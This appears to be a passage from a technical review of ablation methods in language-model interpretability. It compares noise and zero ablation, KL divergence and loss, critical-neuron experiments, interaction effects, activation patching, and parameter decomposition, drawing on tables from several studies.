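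In an early comparison on 81 patients, the number of good matches varied less between random seeds with noise than with zeros. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 5.3% for noise, 9.5% for a method called "ablation" and 23.6% for one called "zero perturbation".

Both of those methods set the selected weights to zero. The team describes the difference between them as mainly computational, yet one matched 26.5% of patients exactly and the other 6.7%. Until someone explains that gap, the comparison is weak evidence that noise is more stable. Noise may also have had more chances than zeroing to match a patient, because the team could vary its strength as well as the layer and the proportion of units damaged.

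Zeroing changes a weight by exactly its own size. The noise typically changed it by more, since σ ranged from 1.1 to 2.0 in the main experiments. At σ = 1.1, about 18% of the affected weights would have changed sign.

Stability here refers to matching patients, which is a different goal from finding essential weights. A drawback of using noise to find essential weights is that a single test would probably miss Llama-7B's super weight. Accuracy barely changed while that weight stayed between half and three times its trained value, and with σ at 1.1, about 64% of random draws would fall in that range.

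### Dividing by the size of the change

Zeroing a large weight is a bigger intervention than zeroing a small one, so it is tempting to divide each effect by the size of the change. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, recommends this for sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that researchers train to break a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any token. Each feature f has a direction d_f and a strength a_f. To ablate it, Noël subtracts it from the main stream h:

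h′ = h − a_f d_f

The size of this change is the length of the vector a_f d_f. Its median was 3.60 for the features active least often and 14.76 for those active most often, so comparing their raw effects means comparing interventions of very different sizes.

In one test on a Gemma model, Noël compared the rarest tenth of an autoencoder's features with features of similar frequency from an untrained, random autoencoder. Across all pairs, the median ratio of the trained feature's effect to the random feature's was 0.683 when measured by raw KL, and 1.687 after he divided KL by the size of each change. Both 95% confidence intervals exclude 1. The comparison involved only 40 features against 35, and the study used only Gemma models, but it shows that correcting for the size of the change can reverse the result.

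Dividing KL by the size of the change does not fully remove the effect of size. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so doubling the change quadruples KL and doubles KL per unit. For very large changes, KL may grow more slowly than the change itself, in which case dividing by size penalises them.

For weights, correcting for the size of the change measures sensitivity rather than the total effect of removal. Suppose that zeroing a weight of 2.0 gives a KL of 0.02 nats, and zeroing a weight of 0.01 gives 0.001. Per unit of change, the small weight scores 0.1 and the large one 0.01, even though removing the large one produces twenty times the KL. Someone deciding which weight to protect from deletion needs the uncorrected figure, because deletion removes the whole weight.

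Dividing KL by a weight's absolute value would also bring back a fault of magnitude ranking. After the rescaling that shrinks a down-projection column to a quarter of its size, zeroing a weight in that column would give the same KL as before, but KL divided by the weight's absolute value would be four times as large. Dividing by the change in the matrix's output avoids this problem, but the result still measures sensitivity, not the effect of removal.

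### When predictions change without getting worse

KL and loss can disagree in real models as well as in invented examples. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) compared them for attention head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. This head makes the model less likely to repeat a word. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love", and the head lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

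The head reduces the loss on average, but when McDougall and colleagues removed its direct effect on the output, they found almost as many tokens where it had been harmful as tokens where it had helped. Most heads in the last three layers were harmful on more than a quarter of tokens. An experimenter who measured only KL would see that the head changes many predictions, but not that a large share of those changes make the predictions worse.

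The team then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, to find out how much of its effect that one mechanism explains. The answer depended on the measure:

| Measure | Effect explained (%) |
|---|---|
| KL from the original model | 76.9 |
| Average change in loss | 82 |
| Average absolute change in loss | 45 |

Increases and decreases in loss cancel in the average change, but both count toward the average absolute change. McDougall and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to the many tokens where the head helps little.

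They also point out that KL can miss a large change in loss. If an ablation lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.001 to 0.0001 and spreads the difference over the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the loss at that position rises by 2.30 nats but KL is only 0.0014. In their data, a sizeable change in loss with almost no KL was more common than the reverse.

For open-ended writing there may be no correct token to compare against. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) describes letting the original model write a response, feeding the same tokens to the ablated model, and averaging the KL divergence between the two models' predictions over those tokens. Both models receive identical text, so an early mistake by the ablated model cannot affect later comparisons. However, this also hides the runaway repetition that ruined Qwen3-30B-A3B's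 written answers when its super experts were removed.

Two lesions with the same KL can also produce different kinds of failure. Roll and colleagues paired feed-forward lesions with attention lesions in the same layer of Gemma-3-1B-IT and Llama-3.2-1B, choosing pairs whose KL differed by a median of about 5%. They recorded how often each damaged model showed each symptom, and found a median distance of 28.3 percentage points between the two sets of rates. Each set came from only 20 prompts, so a single response could change a symptom's rate by five points, and some of the distance is probably noise. They also measured KL only on the first token after each prompt.

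## Critical neurons: joint removal when single removals do little

Removing one unit at a time can miss something the model needs if another unit serves the same purpose, whatever value replaces the removed unit. Qin and colleagues (posted October 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) looked for small groups of units whose joint removal ruins a model. They searched 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, found such a group in every one, and called the members critical neurons.

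### Ranking neurons by their response to noise

The search begins with a 30-token passage from Wikipedia. Qin and colleagues run the model on it once normally and 100 times with random noise added to the numbers that represent the tokens. They score each neuron s by how far its activation A moves on average:

importance of s = (1/100) Σᵢ |Aₛ(clean) − Aₛ(noisy run i)|

They then mask neurons in order of importance, leaving the earlier ones masked, until perplexity has risen at least tenfold (a Delta CE of at least 2.30 nats).

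| Model | Critical neurons | WikiText-103 perplexity, before → after | Delta CE (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.74 → 1.58 million | 11.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 → 6.25 × 10²¹ | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 → 101 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.86 → 22,100 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 → 22,400 | 7.7 |

Perplexity rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B and by a factor of about 2,200 in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The paper's abstract mistakenly attributes the larger rise to the Qwen model.

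Qin and colleagues' search follows the original ranking of neurons without testing which one would do the most damage next. A group it finds may therefore include neurons that contribute nothing, although they call the search greedy and its result minimal. Such neurons are more likely among the 45 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct than in a group of three.

The groups seem stable. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the search found the same three neurons with 16 different texts in five languages. The seven critical neurons of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct were also critical in the earlier Llama-3-70B, where masking them raised perplexity from 4.35 to 33 million.

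### What counts as a neuron

A neuron in this study is an activation at a given layer and index, and masking it means setting it to zero. Most of the critical neurons are outputs of down-projections. Masking output j of a down-projection sets Yᵢⱼ to zero for every token i, which has the same effect as zeroing all of row j of the weight matrix, whereas a super weight is a single entry in such a row. Each row has 8,192 weights in Llama-3.2-1B, so masking four of these outputs is equivalent to zeroing 32,768 weights.

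The published counts suggest that the unit may be narrower than a whole row. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, four neurons are 6.43 in every 100 million, which implies about 62 million neurons in total. The model's attention and feed-forward matrices have only about 377,000 outputs, so the ratio is roughly 165. It is nearly the same in the 3-billion and 8-billion-weight Llama models. The team may have counted each output separately at every token position, although a 30-token text would give a ratio of 30. If a mask covers only some positions, it removes less than a whole row would.

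### Every combination of four neurons

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct each have four critical neurons, which Qin and colleagues number from 0 to 3. They masked every combination of these neurons in both models. The 1B model's baseline is 17.92 in this experiment, compared with 17.74 in their main results.

| Neurons masked | Perplexity, 1B | Delta CE, 1B (nats) | Perplexity, 3B |
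|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.92 | 0 | 13.47 |
| 0 | 18.48 | 0.031 | 13.67 |
| 1 | 18.31 | 0.021 | 13.67 |
| 2 | 18.42 | 0.027 | 13.54 |
| 3 | 18.12 | 0.011 | 13.44 |
| 0, 1 | 19.57 | 0.088 | 14.16 |
| 0, 2 | 19.68 | 0.094 | 13.98 |
| 0, 3 | 19.19 | 0.069 | 14.02 |
| 1, 2 | 19.39 | 0.079 | 13.96 |
| 1, 3 | 18.98 | 0.057 | 14.19 |
| 2, 3 | 19.08 | 0.063 | 13.86 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 24.85 | 0.327 | 18.62 |
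| 0, 1, 3 | 23.83 | 0.285 | 17.78 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 23.46 | 0.269 | 15.39 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 22.69 | 0.236 | 30.22 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1,585,571 | 11.39 | 386,563 |

In the 1B model, removing any one of the four neurons raises the loss by at most 0.03 nats, and removing any three raises it by at most 0.33, but removing all four raises it by 11.39. Qin and colleagues describe the damage from removing any group smaller than four as mild. That understates the effect of removing neurons 1, 2 and 3 from the 3B model, which more than doubles its perplexity.

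In the 3B model, masking neuron 3 when the other three are already masked raises perplexity from 18.62 to 386,563. Masking it alone lowers perplexity slightly, so an experimenter who tested only single removals might wrongly conclude that the model is better off without it.

The team also tracked how DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B answered the question "What is the capital of France?" as critical neurons were masked. With the top-ranked neuron masked, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.738. With two masked, the probability was 0.457 and "Paris" was still the most likely token. With all three masked, it was 0.000005, and 30,697 other tokens were more likely. The loss on "Paris" went from 0.30 to 0.78 to 12.2 nats. The third neuron might have caused the last drop by itself, so this sequence alone does not prove that the neurons work together. Testing every combination, as the team did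 in the two smaller models, would show whether they do.

### Measuring interaction

Interaction is the joint effect of several removals minus the sum of their single effects. For two weights A and B,

interaction = Delta CE(A and B removed) − Delta CE(A removed) − Delta CE(B removed)

Suppose that either of two weights can carry a signal the model needs. The unmodified model has a loss of 2.0 nats. Removing either weight alone leaves the loss at 2.0, but removing both raises it to 6.0. Each single effect is zero and the joint effect is 4.0, so the interaction is 4.0. Zero ablation of one weight at a time would make both look dispensable. An experimenter who forgot to restore the first weight before testing the second would conclude that only the second was essential, whichever order they used.

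Interaction can also be negative. If the signal has to pass through weight A and then weight B, removing either raises the loss from 2.0 to 6.0, and removing both does no further harm. The joint effect is therefore 4.0, while the single effects add up to 8.0, so the interaction is −4.0. Single removals correctly identify both weights here, but adding their effects counts the same damage twice.

For the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the single effects add up to 0.09 nats, so the interaction is 11.30 nats. Testing pairs would hardly have helped to predict this, since the interaction within each pair is only 0.02 to 0.04 nats. The single effects, pairwise interactions and extra effects of removing three neurons together add up to only 0.76 nats. The other 10.6 nats appear only when all four neurons are removed.

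Searching all combinations of weights is infeasible. A model with seven billion weights has 2.5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, which would take nearly 800 billion years to test at one pair per second, and about 10³⁸ sets of four. A short list of candidates is much easier to test. An experimenter can remove all of them together and, if the model collapses, restore them one at a time with the rest still removed. This takes n + 1 runs for n candidates. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, restoring any one of the four neurons undoes at least 97% of the added loss, so this test would reveal the redundancy. The list must include the complete group, though, because removing only three of the four neurons would do almost as little damage as removing one.

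### Why the last removal does most of the damage

Qin and colleagues suggest that the neurons form an interdependent circuit that fails as a unit. Qiu's proposal that models use extreme values to rescale everything else offers a simpler explanation. For example, a token might have 2,048 numbers, four of them 300 and the rest about 0.5. After normalization, the ordinary numbers are about 0.04. Removing three of the large numbers raises them only to 0.08, which later layers might tolerate, because the one that remains is enough to keep them small. Removing the fourth as well raises them to 1.0, about 13 times as large.

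A scaling experiment by Qin and colleagues fits this explanation. They multiplied the seven critical activations in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by a range of factors:

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,296 |
| 1 (unmodified) | 5.54 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.8 |

Reversing the sign of the activations did far less damage than removing them. A reversed spike has the same square, so the root mean square, which sets the scale of the other numbers, stays about the same. The flat stretch between 0.5 and 1 resembles the one Yu and colleagues found for the super weight in Llama-7B.

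Qin and colleagues report one measurement that seems to contradict this. While checking for numerical errors, they found that masking the neurons did not change the model's normalization values at all. It is hard to see how the normalized activations could have stayed the same when the predictions changed so much. They may have compared the learned factors stored in the normalization layers, which masking does not change.

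Massive activations probably account for some of these groups. Gemma-7B failed in the same extreme way when Owen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations. But in three models with about 70 billion weights, Qin and colleagues found that masking up to 1,000 neurons ranked by activation size raised perplexity only modestly. If they averaged each activation over tokens, the averaging could have diluted a spike at the first token. Comparing the critical neurons' positions with those of known spikes would test whether massive activations account for the groups.

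### The same model with its largest weights removed

Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest down-projection weights in Llama-3.2-1B and saw no change in perplexity. Their result and Qin's can both be true because the experiments differed. Subramanian and colleagues removed two individual weights from the base model, while Qin and colleagues removed four whole activations from the instruction-tuned version.

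Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, found small essential groups in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, so the difference in training is unlikely to explain the disagreement. They define a neuron as a row or column of any attention or feed-forward matrix. They looked for neurons with consistently high activations while a model answered four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and a multilingual task, and then masked the highest-ranked ones. Collapse required masking 22 neurons in the base model and 42 in the instruction-tuned version. Masking those 42 reduced accuracy on four benchmarks to zero and raised WikiText-2 perplexity from 17.77 to 807, while masking 42 random neurons raised it to 24.52.

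Ji and colleagues also report that masking neurons with a high norm, meaning rows or columns of large weights, did not reproduce the collapse. This is close to a test of magnitude ranking on whole neurons, and the ranking did not find the neurons that cause the collapse. But they did not mask the 42 critical neurons in smaller combinations, so a few of them could be responsible for all the damage.

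The damage to Qwen3-8B was greater than its perplexity suggests, as with DeepSeek-R1 without its super experts. Masking 126 neurons raised perplexity on C4 only from 15.74 to 19.53, a loss increase of 0.22 nats, yet the model scored zero on all four benchmarks.

Ji and colleagues argue that the neurons do more than supply constant values. When they replaced each neuron's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its average over a generated response, or with its value at the first generated token, accuracy was still zero. But neither replacement would reproduce a spike that occurs at the first token of the prompt. Using a separate value for that token, as Owen and colleagues did with massive activations, would make the test more convincing.

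Individual weights may still be essential in Llama-3.2-1B. The four candidate weights that Su and colleagues found there share a column, so one input feeds four outputs. The match with Qin's four critical neurons may be a coincidence. If it is not, removing that input would disable all four outputs at once, and a single gate or up-projection weight could be essential even though no single output is.

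Qin and colleagues report some evidence against this. Masking the ten highest-ranked neurons in the gate and up projections of the instruction-tuned model raised perplexity from 17.92 to 73.58, far less than the collapse caused by masking the four critical neurons. They do not show whether the ten included the input in question, so the individual gate and up weights are still worth testing.

### When patching and ablation disagree

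Researchers use ablation to test whether a model can work without a component, and activation patching to test whether the component is enough to change an answer. In activation patching, they run the model on one input, copy the component's activation, and insert it while the model processes another input. If the answer switches, the component is sufficient to carry the relevant information.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows why a component can pass one test and fail the other. He considers a model that chooses between two branches of a computation by the sign of a score. Several components, which he calls carriers, add to the score. Let αᵢ(x) be the activity of carrier i on input x, and let βᵢ be the change in score per unit of activity. For inputs A and B that use opposite branches,

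patching carrier i from A into B changes B's score by βᵢ[αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B)]

ablating carrier i changes B's score by −βᵢαᵢ(B)

The effect of patching the carrier depends on how much its activity differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on its activity level on one of them, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

Khemais constructs a case with any number of carriers, but two are enough to show how patching and ablation disagree. Each has β = 1 and an activity of 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B. If nothing else contributes, B's score is −1. Patching either carrier with its activity from A raises the score to 0.5 and switches the branch. Ablating either one raises it only to −0.5, which doesn't switch the branch. Either carrier is therefore sufficient to switch the branch when patched, even though single ablations show that neither is necessary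 by itself. Ablating both leaves a score of zero, which doesn't select either branch.

He calls it conditional collapse when a removal makes the model treat both inputs alike. In his idealized model, the two scores meet halfway between their original values, provided the removed contributions average zero across the two inputs and the rest of the model produces no difference between them. The model then uses the same branch for both inputs and gets exactly one of them wrong. This is a much narrower failure than the loss of language in Qin's experiments.

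Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained to look up values in a list, with questions in two formats. In one network, patching the output of the first feed-forward block switched the answer in 85% of cases. With the related directions removed from the weights that feed this output, the network still answered 57% of questions in the other format correctly. The removal clearly hurt accuracy, but the component was far less necessary than one might conclude from patching alone.

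In another of these networks, the effect of a joint removal could not have been predicted from single removals. Removing part of one attention head made the network answer 93% of questions in format A incorrectly, while accuracy on format B stayed at 96%. Also removing part of the same layer's feed-forward block restored accuracy on format A to 99.7%, but the network then answered 97.7% of questions in format B incorrectly.

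Exact collapse almost never occurs in a trained network, so Khemais also derived a version of the theory that allows for error. Its conditions held in only 10% of the cases he checked, although the predicted collapse happened in 44.5%. He trained all the networks on artificial tasks, and he removed directions from weight matrices rather than removing individual weights. The theory explains how redundancy can mislead an experimenter, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often this happens in large language models.

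### Later layers that compensate

In the two-carrier example, the remaining carrier is sufficient without changing its behavior, so no repair mechanism is needed. In a real model, a removal also changes the inputs to later components, and their responses can reduce the damage.

Khemais cites two lines of evidence for this. In research on the "Hydra effect", removing an attention layer from a language model caused later layers to compensate. Gong and colleagues found backup components in nine models that were inactive until an ablation. These backups also distorted first-order importance scores, which is a problem for any search that uses gradients to choose which weights to test.

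Part of the response can occur within the same layer. An attention head adds its result to the main stream just before the feed-forward block reads it. Let r be the main stream after attention, η the part of it that the removal takes away, and g the combined effect of normalization and the feed-forward block. Removing the head changes the block's output by

g(r − η) − g(r)

A calculation that only subtracts η from the main stream leaves out this response. In Khemais's experiments, the idealized model predicted the altered network's answers less well as the interaction grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across 39 sets of removals. The response can also add to the damage instead of reducing it.

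Later layers can compensate for a removed head, so an ablation can understate what the head contributes to the intact model. Suppose that removing a head would raise cross-entropy by 0.5 nats if every later component kept its original output, but later layers recover 0.4. The measured Delta CE is 0.1 nats, which is the right number for someone who wants to delete the head from this model. An experimenter can measure the 0.5-nat effect by repeating the removal with later outputs fixed at their values from the original run.

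### Testing many combinations at once

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build combinations of removals into their method from the start. Several of them work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Instead of testing existing weights, they train a set of pieces that add up to each weight matrix:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + remainder

Each piece, called a subcomponent, detects one pattern V_c in the input and adds the corresponding pattern U_c to the output. A subcomponent can involve every weight in the matrix, and each weight can belong to many subcomponents.

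A small network predicts how important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a factor between its importance and 1, so a subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can be kept, removed or partly removed. The method penalizes the KL divergence between the original and altered models, and it penalizes high importance values so that as few subcomponents as possible count as necessary. It chooses some combinations of factors at random and finds others adversarially, by adjusting the factors over several steps to maximize the divergence.

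Suppose the two weights that can each carry the same signal form separate subcomponents. If the method gave both an importance of zero, some combinations of removals would include both, so KL would rise sharply and training would push at least one importance back up. Two components that cancel each other create the opposite problem, because removing both is harmless but removing either one alone is not. Testing only the joint removal would miss both components, so Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay close to the original under every combination.

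They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million weights that they had trained on part of the Pile. The method divided the 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into about 10,000 active subcomponents. On average, 205 of these were important at any one token. They then measured how well the model worked when they kept different sets of subcomponents. The last column shows the estimated fraction of the original training computation that would have produced an equally good model.

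| Subcomponents kept | Cross-entropy (nats) | Equivalent training computation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Random partial removal of unimportant ones | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

An increase of 0.13 nats returns the loss to its level after about a quarter of the model's training.

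The adversarial results are weaker. KL from the original was 0.83 nats when the adversary had 20 steps to find a harmful combination, 3.84 with 80 steps, and 25.3 with 160. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is not robust against an adversary with 160 steps or more, but argue that complete robustness would not be desirable.

The adversary can reduce a subcomponent only as far as its importance value allows. Reducing every subcomponent to that limit gives a loss of 2.99, which is 0.28 nats above the original, but at least one less complete removal does enormous damage. The most likely explanation is that some subcomponents rated unimportant cancel each other, so removing only one leaves the other's effect uncancelled. Some groups are therefore still harmless to remove in one combination and destructive to remove in another, even though the training was designed to eliminate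 such groups.

### Whether a weight is the right unit

If Bushnaq and colleagues are right that subcomponents are close to the mechanisms a model uses, removing one weight cuts through several mechanisms and removes a fragment of each. A small invented matrix shows the difficulty:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 2 = 1 + 1 | 0 = 1 − 1 |
| Output 2 | 0 = 1 − 1 | 2 = 1 + 1 |

The first number in each sum belongs to subcomponent P and the second to subcomponent Q. P responds when the two inputs are equal, and Q responds when they are opposite. Two of the four weights are zero, so magnitude ranking places them last and ablating them changes nothing, although both subcomponents have nonzero values in those positions. If the inputs are 1 and 1, the outputs are 2 and 2. Removing Q leaves these outputs unchanged, but zeroing the top-left weight reduces the first output to zero.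 P alone produces the outputs for this input, and no single weight corresponds to P.

The same four weights could also be described as two separate mechanisms, one for each nonzero weight. We can tell which description is better only from the inputs that occur in practice and how later layers use the outputs.

The team found a real example in the second layer of their model, where several attention heads attend strongly to the previous token. One subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix account for much of this behaviour across the heads. Of the query subcomponents the team removed, this was the only one whose removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. A search for a single responsible weight or head would have missed this mechanism.

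The study's evidence comes mainly from one small model, and some subcomponents still seemed to combine two unrelated computations. The study did not include a search for super weights, so it is not evidence that they are the wrong unit. A single weight is the simplest possible subcomponent, with one input and one output, so the method could recover a super weight as a subcomponent if the model uses it as a separate mechanism. OLMo-1B would be a good test because its super weights have published coordinates, but it is about 18 times as large as the model in the study.
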